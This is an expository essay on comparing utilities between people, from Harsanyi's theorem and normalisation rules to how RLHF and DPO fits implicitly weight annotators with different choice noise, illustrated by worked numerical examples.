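A developer who trains on one reward function can choose κ to suit its scale. A decision that affects several people involves several utility functions, each with its own unit and zero, and no single constant can set all the units and zeros. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1930s about what, if anything, links one person's scale to another's. Developers who pool preference data from many annotators face the same problem.

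Suppose Ann and Bob must choose between options A, B and C, and each gets utility 0 if they fail to agree. Option C has the highest total utility. Multiplying Bob's utilities by 3 changes none of his preferences, even between lotteries, but B then has the highest total.

| | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 10 | 0 | 6 | A |
| Bob's utility | 0 | 8 | 5 | B |
| Sum | 10 | 8 | 11 | C |
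| Sum, with Bob's numbers tripled | 10 | 24 | 21 | B |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 30 | C |
| Product, with Bob's numbers tripled | 0 | 0 | 90 | C |

The plain sum therefore fails the invariance check. To repair it, we can give Ann's utilities a weight a and Bob's a weight b. The weighted sum picks A if Bob's relative weight, b/a, is below 0.8, C if it is between 0.8 and 2, and B if it is above 2. Many proposed rules for combining utilities amount to different ways of setting b/a.

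### Harsanyi's theorem and its weights

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that a group must use a weighted sum if it meets three conditions. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states them as follows:

- Each member's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
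- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
- If every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. If some member also strictly prefers it, so does the group.

The example shows why these conditions make the group's utility a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's. Let W be the group's utility, with W = 0 for the fallback, and compare two lotteries. One gives C or the fallback with equal probability. The other gives A with probability 30%, B with probability 31.25%, and the fallback otherwise. Ann's expected utility is 3 in both lotteries and Bob's is 2.5 in both, so each is indifferent between them, and the group must be too. Because the group also maximises expected utility, 0.5W(C) = 0.3W(A) + 0.3125W(B). If we write W(A) as 10a and W(B) as 8b, this becomes W(C) = 6a + 5b.

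The group can choose how much it values A and B relative to the fallback, but those two values determine the value of C and, by the same argument, the value of any other option. The only constraint the conditions place on a and b is that both are positive.

The weights are constants with units. Ann's weight is measured in group value per unit of Ann's utility, and Bob's in group value per unit of his. When Bob's numbers triple, his weight must fall to a third, just as a price per metre falls when quoted per foot. The highest sum switched from C to B because Bob's weight stayed the same.

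Harsanyi's result is often stated as an unweighted sum. Greaves points out that this form is correct only if one chooses each person's scale so that the weights are absorbed into the utilities. Greaves also accepts that the theorem supports at most a weighted version of utilitarianism. In *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Mononen likewise points out that the weights cannot be identified separately from the utilities, much as β cannot be separated from the reward in the Boltzmann model. Mononen also shows that both can often be identified if people depart from expected utility theory.

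A separate dispute is about whether the theorem's utilities, which come from choices between lotteries, measure how well off people are. Suppose that Ann's and Bob's well-being is the square of their utility, because both dislike taking risks with their well-being. Well-being then totals 100 for A, 64 for B and 61 for C, so a utilitarian who adds well-being picks A, although the sum of utilities picks C. Because utility and well-being can differ in this way, Amartya Sen and John Weymark concluded that Harsanyi had not justified utilitarianism.

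Greaves replies that before decision theory existed, "well-being" had no meaning precise enough to settle which of these scales was right, so Harsanyi was entitled to choose the scale based on lotteries. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) instead defend the theorem by assuming that a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. The theorem then implies that outcomes are ranked by a weighted version of the utilitarian's own sum. This defence depends heavily on the assumption, which fails in the example with squares because no choice of a and b ranks A above B and B above C.

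The conditions are also open to question. If Bob's relative weight is 1.25, the group values A and B equally, so it must be indifferent between choosing A and tossing a coin between A and B. Many people think the coin toss is fairer because it gives Bob a chance, an objection Peter Diamond raised in 1967. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post on what utility function to give a friendly AI, takes Harsanyi's side. It argues that the axioms deserve more trust than the intuition that equality needs a separate term, and that a designer who cannot keep both should drop the term. Someone who finds the coin toss fairer has a reason to reject the second condition instead.

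### What each kind of comparison allows

*Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* distinguishes two main kinds of interpersonal comparison. A comparison of levels relates Ann's utility from one option to Bob's utility from the same or another option, as in "Ann with C is better off than Bob with C". A comparison of differences relates changes in their utility between options, as in "Ann gains more from A over B than Bob loses".

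Without either kind, almost no rules are possible. Suppose a rule ranks two options using only people's utilities for those two, and its ranking must not change when any person's utilities are put on a different scale. Ann's utilities for A, B and C are 10, 0 and 6, and Bob's are 0, 8 and 5, so Ann prefers both A and C to B, while Bob prefers B to both. Multiplying Ann's utilities by 0.6 turns her 10 and 0 for A and B into 6 and 0, which are her utilities for C and B. Multiplying Bob's by 3/8 and adding 5 turns his 0 and 8 for A and B into 5 and 8, which are his utilities for C and B. The rule must therefore rank C against B as it ranks A against B, and by similar steps the same person must win every disagreement.

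The rule cannot call every disagreement a tie. If it did, A would tie with C, and also with an option worth 6.5 to Ann and 5.5 to Bob. C would then have to tie with that option, although both people prefer it to C.

Kenneth Arrow proved the general result for ordinal utilities in 1951, and Sen showed in 1970 that it still holds when each person's utilities form an interval scale. Sen, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, and Kevin Roberts then worked out what becomes possible when some comparisons between people are meaningful. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) surveys much of this work.

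| What can be compared between people | Changes of scale that must not matter | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A separate unit and zero for each person | Dictatorship by one named person |
| Differences only | A shared change of unit, a separate zero for each person | The sum of utilities |
| Levels only | The same increasing transformation for everyone | Judging by one position, such as the worst-off person's (maximin); leximin |
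| Levels and differences | A shared change of unit and zero | The sum of utilities; leximin |

Leximin compares the worst-off people first and, if they tie, the next worst off. All the rows assume that an improvement for everyone is an improvement for the group, and all except the top one assume that swapping people's names makes no difference. Some entries need further conditions, such as the bottom row's requirement that the ranking not depend on people the choice doesn't affect, which excludes rules that weight people by their rank in the distribution. Adding continuity, which means that tiny changes in utility must not reverse a strict ranking, then excludes leximin and leaves only the sum.

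The row for differences has a short proof when there are two people. Giving 4 to Ann and 0 to Bob is as good as giving 0 to Ann and 4 to Bob, because names don't matter. Each person's zero is arbitrary, so we can add 6 to both of Ann's numbers and 1 to both of Bob's. This makes (10, 1) as good as (6, 5), which is option C. Option A is (10, 0), which is worse than (10, 1), so C beats A. The same steps show that any two options with equal sums are equally good. The proof uses no lotteries, but it assumes that one unit is the same amount for Ann as for Bob, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.

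If Ann's and Bob's utility levels are comparable too, maximin also picks C, since the worse-off person gets 5 under C and 0 under A or B. Tripling only Bob's numbers is then no longer a permitted change of scale, because it would change who is better off.

### The product of gains

In 1950 John Nash proposed choosing the option with the largest product of people's gains over the fallback. C has the largest product whether or not Bob's numbers are tripled, because tripling them multiplies every product by 3. Shifting the zero of someone's scale doesn't change the choice either, because each gain is the difference between a person's utility for an option and their utility for the fallback.

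The product avoids dictatorship without interpersonal comparisons because it uses a third outcome, the fallback, whenever it ranks two options. It also violates Harsanyi's second condition. The products for A and B are both 0, but an even lottery between them gives expected gains of 5 and 4, with a product of 20. A group that maximised expected utility could not be indifferent between two options but prefer a coin toss between them to either. Someone who shares Diamond's view of the coin toss may consider this an advantage of the product.

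At C, the product acts like a weighted sum with weights of 1/6 for Ann and 1/5 for Bob, the reciprocals of their gains. Bob's weight is 1.2 times Ann's, but this ratio depends on the solution and would change with the available options. Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* calls a rule like this a collective normalisation, because one person's scale depends on the other's utilities. An individual normalisation sets each person's scale separately and then adds the scaled utilities.

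### Range and variance normalisation

The simplest individual normalisation, called range normalisation or the zero-one rule, gives each person's best option a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0. Ann's range is 10 and Bob's is 8, so Bob's utilities get 10/8 = 1.25 times the weight of Ann's. The normalised totals are 1 for A, 1 for B and 1.225 for C. If Bob's numbers triple, his range triples too, so these totals stay the same.

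Variance normalisation rescales each person's utilities to have the same variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If the three options count equally, the variance is 16.9 for Ann and 10.9 for Bob. Their standard deviations, the square roots of these variances, are 4.11 and 3.30, so Bob's weight relative to Ann's is again about 1.25.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue for normalizing by variance. They mostly discuss one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but the mathematics is the same, with theories in place of people and degrees of belief as extra weights. Their guiding idea is that theories a person finds equally credible should have equal influence on that person's decisions.

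One objection to range normalisation is that it gives too much weight to theories that sort all options into two classes. Suppose Sophie can lie to a murderer to save her family. She has a little belief in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong, and otherwise believes in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Under range normalisation, lying loses the whole range of the absolutist theory, while saving a family of four gains about one five-billionth of the utilitarian range. Sophie must therefore not lie, even if she thinks the absolutist theory has only a one in a hundred million chance of being true.

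Cotton-Barratt and colleagues then make "equal say" precise in two ways. One is to measure a theory's say by its distance from the nearest theory that gives every option the same value, since such a theory has no say. Ann's values, (10, 0, 6), are a point in three-dimensional space. The nearest point with three equal coordinates is (5.33, 5.33, 5.33), at a distance of 7.1, and Bob's distance is 5.7. Ordinary distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equalising it equalises the variance. If distance instead means the largest difference in any coordinate, the result is range normalisation, and if it means the sum of the differences, the result is a rule based on average distance from the median.

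Their other argument borrows the idea of voting power. If we start from complete uncertainty about how belief will be divided between theories, a tiny increase in the belief in one theory sometimes changes the decision. Giving every theory the same probability of causing a change supports a rule based on the average difference between two options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think the size of the improvement should count too, measured on the theory's own normalised scale, and they prove that only variance normalisation then gives every theory equal power. They prefer variance because it is the only rule that both arguments can support, though they admit that ordinary distance is not obviously the right kind of distance.

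### Armstrong's axioms

Armstrong worked on the same project but came to a different view. Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory* lists properties that a way of combining utility functions should have. Besides individual normalisation, continuity and indifference to how options are labelled, the list contains these axioms:

- **Utility reflection:** reversing all of someone's preferences reverses the sign of the normalised utilities and leaves their size alone.
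- **Cloning indifference:** deleting one of two options that are equivalent on every utility function changes nothing.
- **Irrelevance:** removing a possible observation that no utility function cares about changes nothing. A weak and a strong version differ in when they apply.

Range normalisation satisfies all of them, but variance normalisation violates cloning indifference. If we add an exact copy of B to the example, Bob's relative weight rises from 1.25 to 1.30 under variance normalisation and stays at 1.25 under range normalisation. C is still chosen here, but in a closer case adding the copy could change the choice.

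Variance normalisation is also sensitive to irrelevant observations. Suppose the next decision will affect either only Ann or only Bob, with equal probability, and the group learns which before it chooses. If the decision affects Ann, the agenda is printed in blue or black ink with equal probability. If it affects Bob, the ink is always black. A policy can specify a different option for each colour of Ann's agenda, so her expected utility from a policy depends on the average of two choices. Averaging halves its variance and leaves Bob's unchanged, so the irrelevant ink colour raises Ann's weight by 41%. Her range doesn't change, since a policy can still specify her best or worst option for both colours. Armstrong calls this sensitivity a big worry because it means nobody can analyse a decision using only the facts relevant to it.

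These axioms do not include independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the ranking of two options not depend on which others are available. Armstrong notes that no reasonable normalisation satisfies it unless one utility function alone determines the result, for essentially the same reason that Ann or Bob had to win every disagreement.

### An option that nobody wants

This dependence on other options is the main objection to normalisation. If we add an option D, worth −90 to Ann and 0 to Bob, Ann's range becomes 100 while Bob's stays at 8, so Bob's relative weight rises to 12.5. Nobody would choose D, since Ann likes it least and Bob likes no option less. But the normalised totals are now 1 for A, 1.9 for B, 1.585 for C and 0 for D, so Bob could switch the group's choice from C to B, his favourite, by putting D on the agenda.

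| Rule | Bob's relative weight without D | Choice | Bob's relative weight with D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.25 | C | 12.5 | B |
| Variance | 1.25 | C | 12.1 | B |
| Best option minus average option | 1.27 | C | 6.0 | B |

Armstrong finds the rule in the bottom row the most intuitively appealing, because an agent's job is to move from a random outcome to the best one, but the rule has the same problem. Nash's product still picks C if the fallback stays at 0, since D would leave Ann worse off than no agreement. If D became the fallback, the product would pick B, because the gains multiply to 720 for B (90 × 8) and 480 for C (96 × 5). A threat can therefore change which option Nash's product picks, just as adding an option to the agenda can change the choice under range normalisation.

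Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply by distinguishing narrow rules, which normalise within each decision, from broad rules, which use one scale for all the decisions someone might face. Under a broad rule, each person's scale reflects the expected range or variance over possible menus, with probabilities fixed in advance. Putting D on one menu then changes nothing, but the probability of D appearing still matters. Suppose every menu contains A, B and C, and some also contain D. Broad range normalisation picks C if fewer than 1 menu in 15 includes D, while broad variance normalisation picks C if fewer than about 1 in 64 includes it. Variance is more sensitive here because it squares Ann's large loss.

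Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also reject narrow rules because such rules can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A. On a menu of two options, a narrow rule gives each person's preference the same size, so it amounts to a majority vote, and majority votes among as few as three people can produce such a cycle. The disadvantage of broad rules is that they require knowing roughly where an option falls among all possible options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this because they want a standard for what is correct, not a procedure that people can easily follow.

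Armstrong also replies that the range covers only the expected utilities of policies the agent could actually follow, not every horror someone can imagine. This would exclude D if D were impossible. A commenter on the post about axioms worries that otherwise someone could rig the result by modelling impossible outcomes that are extreme under one theory and neutral under another. But the same commenter also argues for broad rules, because if the weights are set before anyone knows what is possible, they should not change with that knowledge.

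Another commenter suggested avoiding the problem by comparing people at the margin, giving one dollar the same value on every utility function, which makes D irrelevant. However, if a dollar is worth 0.1 on Ann's scale and 0.4 on Bob's, Bob's utilities get a quarter of the weight of Ann's, and the group picks A. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, objects to using money this way because rich people tend to gain less utility from each dollar, so their preferences count for more.

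### Whether there is anything to measure

People might instead set the weights by finding out how strongly Ann and Bob feel. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that this question has no acceptable answer if well-being consists only of satisfying preferences.

If preferences only form an order, the argument goes, we can say whether someone is at the top of their ranking, at the bottom or in between, but we cannot compare two people who are both in between. Counting the options above and below each person doesn't help, because how to count options is arbitrary and there are infinitely many lotteries. If preferences form an interval scale without limits, everyone is infinitely far from the top and bottom. Only a bounded interval scale allows comparisons, and Hausman thinks the zero-one rule is then the only correct way to make them. If Ann and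 Bob are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preference satisfied, so saying that one is still worse off relies on some other idea of well-being.

This version of the rule covers everything a person has conceived of, not just the options on a menu, and it has nothing to do with fairness. It still has strange results. If Ann gets B, the worst thing she has ever imagined, and then learns to imagine D, which is worse, her preference satisfaction rises from 0% to 90%, although nothing else in her life has changed. A commenter on a summary of the article adds that the rule would make a bacterium's move from its worst to its best state as good as a human's, at least if bacteria have preferences that matter. Hausman regards such results as evidence against identifying well-being with preference satisfaction, because morality needs comparisons between people and this theory gives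 the wrong ones.

Weintraub (1996), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, argues that Hausman fails to establish the zero-one rule. Weintraub also doubts that a theory of well-being is bad if it leads to bad comparisons between people, because the same reasoning would undermine other plausible theories.

Harsanyi's second argument does not supply the comparisons between people either. It asks which option an impartial observer would prefer with an equal chance of becoming Ann or Bob. To answer, the observer has to compare being Ann with A to being Bob with B, and Hausman asks whose preference this is. An actual bystander's preference doesn't settle who is better off. If the observer prefers Ann's position because she is better off there, the preference depends on the comparison and cannot explain it.

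Another view is that people's welfare can be compared, but only given an account of what welfare consists of. If it consists of pleasure, or of health, friendship and freedom, we compare people by how much of those things they have. Pivato observes that some of these comparisons are uncontroversial. For example, someone who is safe and healthy among friends is better off than someone dying of haemorrhagic fever, and people routinely compare their own lives at different ages. Comparison becomes difficult again when health, wealth, freedom and relationships are combined into a single index, because someone has to choose the weights, and people with different goals may not accept the same ones.

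Pivato responds by using rough comparisons and accepting that they leave some questions open. In the example, if observers agree only that one unit of Bob's utility is worth between 0.9 and 1.5 units of Ann's, they can conclude that C is best. With a range from 0.5 to 1.5, they could rule out B but could not choose between A and C.

People can also normalise utilities for fairness, without claiming to measure anything. A group might give everyone the same range, while admitting that some people care more than others, because someone with extremely strong preferences (a "utility monster") would otherwise dominate every sum. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish this reading from two others, on which normalised scales show how utilities really compare or provide a common scale where no true comparison exists. They don't choose between the three, and they disagree among themselves about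 whether equal say bears on how theories really compare. The choice of reading affects how serious the problem with option D is. If normalisation is meant to measure Ann's preferences, it is plainly an error for her feelings about B and C to seem to shrink when someone mentions D. A fairness rule should instead be judged by whether Ann has had a fair share of influence, and under the narrow version Bob's control of the agenda suggests that she hasn't.

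### Real changes in welfare and changes of unit

Even if Ann and Bob share a unit, some welfare rules seem to depend on its size. Prioritarianism holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian applies a function g, which rises ever more slowly, to each person's welfare w and adds up the results. The Kolm–Pollak rule, for instance, uses g(w) = −exp(−λw).

Suppose the shared unit is a util, and a new option E gives Ann and Bob 4 utils each. With λ = 0.1, the total is −1.37 for A and −1.34 for E, so E is better. In a unit ten times as large, A becomes (1, 0) and E becomes (0.4, 0.4). If λ stays at 0.1, the total is −1.90 for A and −1.92 for E, so A is better.

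The legal scholar Matthew Adler rejects the Kolm–Pollak rule because it violates multiplicative invariance, the requirement that multiplying everyone's welfare by the same positive number must never change a ranking. The only prioritarian rules that meet this requirement are the Atkinson rules, such as adding up the square roots of people's welfare, and these don't work when someone's life is so bad that their welfare is negative.

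*Utils and Shmutils* (Nebel 2021), a review of Adler's book, shows that no prioritarian rule can satisfy multiplicative invariance if welfare can be negative. In a short version of the argument, g(0) = 0 and a loss of w exactly offsets a gain of 1, so g(1) + g(−w) = 0. Multiplicative invariance then requires g(2) + g(−2w) = 0. But because g rises ever more slowly, g(2) is less than twice g(1) and g(−2w) is less than twice g(−w), so g(2) + g(−2w) is negative.

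Multiplicative invariance also excludes the view that we should give priority to people only when their welfare is below a sufficient level, such as 50. On that view, (45, 45) is better than (60, 30), but doubling everything gives (90, 90) and (120, 60), which are equally good because nobody is below 50. The condition also excludes the view that adding a person makes the world better only if that person's welfare is above some positive critical level.

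Nebel concludes only that a change of unit gives no reason to reject these views, not that they are right. The constant λ has the unit of one over welfare, so if it is 0.1 per util, it is 1 per new unit. With λ converted this way, E is better than A on both scales. Adler's condition treats a change of unit like a change in welfare. Switching from utils to another unit, which Nebel calls shmutils, changes the numbers but not anyone's life. Cutting everyone's welfare to a tenth is a real change, and a rule may rank the options differently afterwards.

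Nebel compares this to growth over time. If a tree doubles in height every year, its height after a time t is its starting height times 2^(t/1 year). Suppose two such trees start at one metre, and one grows for a year and the other for two. Their average height is then 3 metres, less than the 3.4 metres of a third tree that starts at the same height and grows for a year and nine months. If all these periods were twelve times as long, the average height of the first two trees would be greater than the height of the third. Nobody infers from this that the year is a natural unit of time, because the formula contains a constant, 1 year, that one can convert to 12 months.

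The theory needs an extra constant, λ, which Nebel does not claim exists. Physicists accept a gravitational constant because they can measure it, but the evidence for λ would have to be ethical judgments. For example, someone who thinks that A is exactly as good as 3.8 utils for each person sets λ at 0.1 per util, just as indifference between lotteries sets a utility.

In the original choice between A, B and C, the group should still choose C if Bob's numbers triple because someone changed his unit. But a utilitarian should switch to B if the numbers triple because Bob comes to care three times as much, on a scale he shares with Ann. Normalising gives C in both cases, because dividing Bob's numbers by their range or standard deviation removes the tripling whether it came from a change of unit or a real change in the strength of his preferences.

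## What pooled preference data does with differences in scale

A normalisation rule specifies how much each person's preferences count. Developers who train language models on human preferences usually don't state one. They pool comparisons from many annotators and fit a single Bradley–Terry reward, as if one person had given all the answers. When annotators disagree, the fit still weights their preferences, by amounts that depend on how consistently each annotator chooses.

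### Choice noise as the unit

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the usual model, in which each annotator has a separate utility function but everyone's choices contain the same amount of Boltzmann noise. The data show only the pooled win rate of one answer over another, which is the average of the annotators' choice probabilities.

An annotator's choices alone cannot show whether they have strong preferences or a high β. Giving everyone the same β removes the ambiguity by measuring each person's utility in units of their own noise. Consistent annotators then count as caring more than tired or careless ones.

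Suppose 60% of annotators mildly prefer answer X to answer Y, with a utility gap of 1, and 40% strongly prefer Y, with a gap of 4. If the two gaps are on the same scale, average utility favours Y by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1. With only two answers, the fitted reward gap is the log-odds of the pooled win rate.

| β | The 60% choose X | The 40% choose X | Pooled win rate of X | Fitted reward of X minus Y |
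|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 40.1% | 47.6% | −0.10 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.8% | 44.6% | −0.22 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.03% | 52.9% | +0.11 |
| 5 | 99.3% | Almost 0% | 59.6% | +0.39 |

When β is small, choice probabilities rise almost linearly with the utility gap, so averaging the probabilities is nearly the same as averaging the utilities. When β is large, almost everyone picks their favourite every time, so the fit approaches a head count of 60 to 40. The option with the higher fitted reward changes from Y to X at a β of about 1.6, even though everyone's utilities stay the same.

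The fit passes the invariance check when everyone's unit changes by the same factor and β changes to match. If we change the unit for the 40% alone, so that their gap is 1 and their β is four times everyone else's, the data and the fitted reward stay the same, but average utility now favours X by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Whether the fit at β = 1 favours the right answer therefore depends on how different people's utilities compare, which the data do not contain.

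Disagreement also shrinks the fitted reward gap. At β = 1 the gap is 0.22 instead of 1, so with κ = 0.5 and equal reference probabilities, the trained policy produces Y 61% of the time instead of 88%.

Collecting ratings instead of comparisons does not solve the problem. *PEBS* (2026) points out that some annotators use a narrow range of a 0–100 scale, others spread their ratings widely, and others start from a different baseline, so a reward model that pools their ratings fits an average that matches no actual rater. *MixDPO* (2026) lets the strength of preferences vary between people and infers the distribution of strengths from comparisons, but that distribution also reflects how consistently each person chooses.

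### Three or more answers

With more than two answers, an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit with unlimited data ranks them by Borda score, which comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to an answer drawn at random from those in the data set. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each answer, averaged over its opponents, equals the observed one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO inherits the aggregation problem, because it changes how developers represent the reward but not whose preferences count.

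*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the Borda ranking differs from the ranking by average reward. Two groups of equal size have different rewards for three answers. The first group's rewards are 6, 1 and 4, and the second group's are 3, 9 and 4, so the averages are 4.5, 5 and 4. If β = 1 and the data set contains all three answers equally often, the fit ranks the first answer above the second. Halving either β or everyone's rewards puts the second answer on top.

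The ranking also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. If the third answer makes up 2% of the answers in the data and the other two are equally common, the second answer ranks highest, but at 4% the first one does. Shirali and colleagues also estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew opinion surveys. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions, and the top option for 136.

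In the example with three answers, small majorities prefer the second to the first and the second to the third, and a larger majority prefers the first to the third. These majorities agree with the average rewards, but the fit with equal sampling reverses the top two answers. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds that the same reversal can occur when people pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. It also gives a test for whether any single reward can reproduce the data, which is to sum the log-odds of the first answer over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. With a single reward, the differences cancel and the sum is zero. In this example the sum is about −0.23, so no single reward can reproduce the data. If people pay equal attention to every comparison, the reward is only rescaled and the data pass the test, but with unequal attention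 the data generally fail.

Near-copies of an answer can also change the fit, much as a copied option changes the weights under variance normalisation. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. It requires a measure of distance between answers, so the developer has to choose another scale.

### How much average utility a method can lose

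Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, bound how much average utility can be lost. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and that all users choose with the same β. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the worst possible population and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means the method can lose half of the achievable average utility. If a KL limit applies, the comparison is with the best policy within the same limit.

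Utilities here run from 0 to 1, so β has the same value as β times the range of utility, which is a pure number. That number is the log-odds that a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0, so a β of 4.6 means that users pick the worse answer 1% of the time. If utilities ran from 0 to 100, the same users would have a β of 0.046, and the bounds would have to use β times the range, which would still be 4.6.

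All the main bounds involve the quantity

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

D is the slope of the choice curve at a gap of 0 divided by its average slope between 0 and the largest possible gap. It measures how much less an extra unit of utility affects choices when the gap is already large. D is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.34 at β = 4.6, and 5 at β = 10.

If each user gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D when there are many answers. For example, suppose that β is 4.6 and that 19% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from every other answer, while the other 81% get 0 from A and 0.1 from each of the others. A then wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and so does every other answer. A's average utility is 0.19, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but the data don't distinguish it from them, so a method can do no better than choose at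 random.

The table gives the bounds for three cases. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for training a policy on a fitted reward model. Nash learning has no reward model, and its goal is a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons against any other policy's.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least D | At least D |
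| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF and DPO | At most D²; at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β; unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs |

The guarantee is better for values of β that make users' answers noisier, for the same reason that a judge who sometimes errs can reveal more about a reward than a perfect one. But the guarantee assumes unlimited data, and a developer needs more answers when they are noisier.

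A KL limit can harm RLHF by forcing a choice between answers that the reward model has ranked badly. Suppose β = 10 and there are three answers, A, B and C. Nearly everyone gets utility 1 from C, 0.1 from A and 0 from B, but one person in 5,000 gets 1 from B and 0 from the others. Almost all comparisons in the data involve C. Both A and B nearly always lose to C, but B wins slightly more often (0.025% of the time, against 0.022% for A) because a few people strongly prefer it. The fitted reward is therefore higher for B than for A, although A has 500 times B's average utility. If the reference policy almost never produces C and the KL limit is 0.69 nats, the trained policy cannot move much probability to C, so it puts nearly all its probability on B. Nash learning avoids this because A wins most direct comparisons with B. The example requires a data set very different from the reference policy's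 own answers, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match.

Distortion is a ratio of utilities, so it needs a zero as well as a unit. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities changes no choice, but it lowers the ratio in the example with the 19% minority from 2.3 to 1.1. The bounds are meaningful only if a utility of 0 has a fixed meaning, such as that the answer is of no use to the person. Assuming a shared range also means comparing utilities between people, but it is a weaker assumption than the zero-one rule because a user with mild preferences need not use the whole range.

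### The sign estimator

Gölz and colleagues' lower bound covers every possible population, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show in *The Sign Estimator* that a method can do better if people's differences follow a regular pattern.

A utility vector represents a person's preferences as a list of weights on features of an answer. The vector's direction shows what the person values, and its length shows how strongly, relative to the noise in their choices. The standard fit underweights people with long vectors. If the differences in features between answers follow a normal distribution, the fit points in the direction of a weighted average of people's vectors, and each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. An annotator who chooses 50–50 has a variance of 0.25, and one who picks the same answer 99% of the time has a variance of about 0.01, so near-certainty can cut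 a person's weight by a factor of about 25.

Aouad and colleagues also give an example with two options. If 70% of people gain 1 from one of them, they choose it 73% of the time, and those choices alone make up 51% of all choices. The fit therefore favours that option however much the other 30% lose.

The sign estimator instead estimates the direction of the population's average vector. Because the vectors are averaged before the result is scaled to length 1, someone whose preferences are twice as strong relative to their noise counts twice as much. Scaling each person's vector first would give everyone equal influence. Aouad and colleagues justify this target by Harsanyi's theorem, but the theorem does not determine the weights, which here come from the assumption of equal noise. The average vector's length does not matter for their purpose, because a developer can absorb it into κ.

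The standard fit uses a logistic loss, which penalises wrong predictions more when they are more confident. The sign estimator only counts how many comparisons the reward gets wrong, so its best fit agrees with the majority on every pair if it can. Following the majority ranks answers by average utility if the population is symmetric, meaning that any deviation from the average utilities is as common as its opposite. When two answers have the same average utility, these deviations cancel and the pooled win rate is exactly 50%. Raising one answer's average then raises its win rate above 50%, so the majority prefers it.

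In the case with 60% mild and 40% strong preferences, symmetry fails, and the sign estimator makes the same mistake as the standard fit. At β = 2 it picks X, which wins 52.9% of comparisons. The two methods always agree when there is only one pair. They can differ when one reward has to cover many pairs, because minimizing the logistic loss may then put one pair in the wrong order to fit the margins on others.

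To test the estimator, Aouad and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play 200 real people, based on their answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of responses, the model gave the probability that each persona would prefer one response to the other. Aouad and colleagues then fitted a utility vector to each persona and sampled anonymous choices from these vectors.

| Spread of preferences | Angle from the average, standard fit | Angle, sign estimator | Pairs ranked wrongly, standard fit | Pairs ranked wrongly, sign estimator |
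|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 63.2° | 41.6° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Scaled up 12 times | 74.4° | 49.7° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method has some robustness to violations of it. It also beat an algorithm that sorted annotators into two, three or five groups, even though that algorithm was given information about which answers came from the same person. A later version of *The Sign Estimator* reports that the method also predicts preferences better on real feedback data. However, the average vector used as the truth in the simulation was in units of choice noise, so a persona counted more in the average if GPT-4o-mini answered more confidently for it. The simulation therefore could not test whether noise is a fair unit for comparing people.

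### What it helps to know about who answered

We cannot tell from anonymous comparisons which answer has the higher average utility unless we assume something like symmetry. The pooled win rate of 52.9% at β = 2 could come from the divided population, whose average utility is higher for Y, or from a population in which everyone slightly prefers X. Shirali and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any continuous model of choice with at least two types of user.

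Even two answers from the same person help measure how much people differ. If everyone had the same 0.529 probability of choosing X, a person asked twice would choose it both times with probability 0.529², or 28%. In the divided population the figure is 47%, because the same people keep choosing X. Shirali and colleagues use this excess to correct DPO. The correction is an approximation that works best when the differences between people are moderate.

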